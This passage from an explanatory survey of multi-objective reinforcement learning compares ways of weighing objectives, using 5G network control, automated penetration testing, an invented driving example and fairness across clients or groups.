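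Demirel and colleagues tested the system in detailed simulations of a 5G network, in which it had to adapt transmissions to changing radio conditions. They report that it outperformed both ordinary reinforcement learning, which cannot adapt one policy to different goals, and the leading method in current 5G systems. In a separate test of how requests are translated, extra training raised the share that a small language model translated entirely correctly from 11.3% to 98%. Because the operator states the goals, the results measure how well the system serves the operator, not whether it is fair to the network's customers, whose interests may conflict.

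*Behaviour-Diverse Automatic Penetration Testing* (2022) uses the weighted Chebyshev rule for another single owner. In penetration testing, somebody attacks a computer network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The paper gives a good reason not to use linear weights, since the layout of the network can create dents in the Pareto front. The method applies the Chebyshev formula to the critic's estimates at each policy update, and a designer can try many sets of weights to obtain different trade-offs.

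Like Chebyshev Q-learning, this approach risks balancing the objectives separately in each state instead of over the whole attack. That may matter less here than in the orchard, because a tester who wants varied attacks can use an unbalanced policy as long as it differs from the others, while someone dividing fruit has to settle on one division.

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, by Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, gives an invented driving example of the fixed-weight rule. A passenger who is in no hurry, wants to save money and has a bad back puts weights of 0.1 on speed, 0.5 on cost and 0.4 on comfort. As the car approaches a speed bump, the rewards for speed, cost and comfort are (−0.4, 0.4, 2.1) if it brakes and (5, −0.2, −1) if it accelerates. The weighted sums are 1 for braking and 0 for accelerating, so the car brakes.

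The units matter even for a single passenger. If the designer tripled the numbers for speed without changing the weights, the sums would be 0.92 for braking and 1 for accelerating, and the car would accelerate over the bump. The passenger would notice the mistake and could correct the weights, but a pedestrian whose safety was one of the entries couldn't change them. Deschamps and colleagues also mention accidents in which the car must weigh its passengers' safety against pedestrians', but the speed bump example doesn't show how to set the weights in those cases.

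### Clients and groups with different interests

Deschamps and colleagues give another invented example in which the entries belong to different parties. A delivery company works for two large clients, and each delivery earns a reward of (1, 0) or (0, 1). The company applies max-min welfare to the two totals, because a neglected client might end its contract.

A truck that always serves the same client scores 0, because the other client gets no deliveries. If a truck makes ten deliveries and picks a client at random each time, the less-served client gets about 3.8 on average. A truck that keeps track of past deliveries can give each client exactly 5. The company is fair in order to keep both contracts, so a client that could not leave would have less protection.

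Another response to conflicting interests is to give each group its own policy. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns from people's comparisons of pairs of behaviours, both overall and by how well each fits particular values. The algorithm learns a reward vector with one entry per value and groups people who weight the values similarly, then trains a policy for each group using that group's weights.

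Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measure how accurately each group's weights reproduce its members' preferences and how much the groups differ from one another. They compare their method with simpler methods and an earlier algorithm that learns from preferences, using two simulated decision problems. None of this requires a compromise between groups. A route planner doesn't need one, because it can give different travellers different routes, but an orchard can follow only one policy at a time. If one group's weights favour A and another's favour C, somebody has to choose between them or find a third option. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that earlier work learned a single policy from such groups, which requires a rule for combining them.

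Linear weights also limit what the algorithm can learn about a group. If the values were the two parties' returns, the algorithm would misrepresent any group whose favourite policy was B, even before anyone weighed that group's preferences against other groups'.

The clearest use of an ideal-based rule between different people comes from prediction rather than reinforcement learning. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) applies the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to a single model that makes predictions for several groups, measuring each group's gain as its improvement over a baseline.

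Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model's error can fall from 0.40 to 0.10 for one group but only from 0.50 to 0.40 for another. Suppose also that when one group gains a share of its possible improvement, the other loses the same share of its own. Minimising the higher of the two errors would leave both groups at 0.40, which is the best possible result for the second group but no improvement for the first. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each group half of its possible improvement, with errors of 0.25 and 0.45.

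The rule avoids giving up a large gain for one group to get a small gain for another group that is harder to predict. The second group still has nearly twice the first group's error, which its members may find unfair if wrong predictions harm them. With more than two groups, the rule may also allow several solutions, including Pareto-dominated ones that Imai's extension would rule out.
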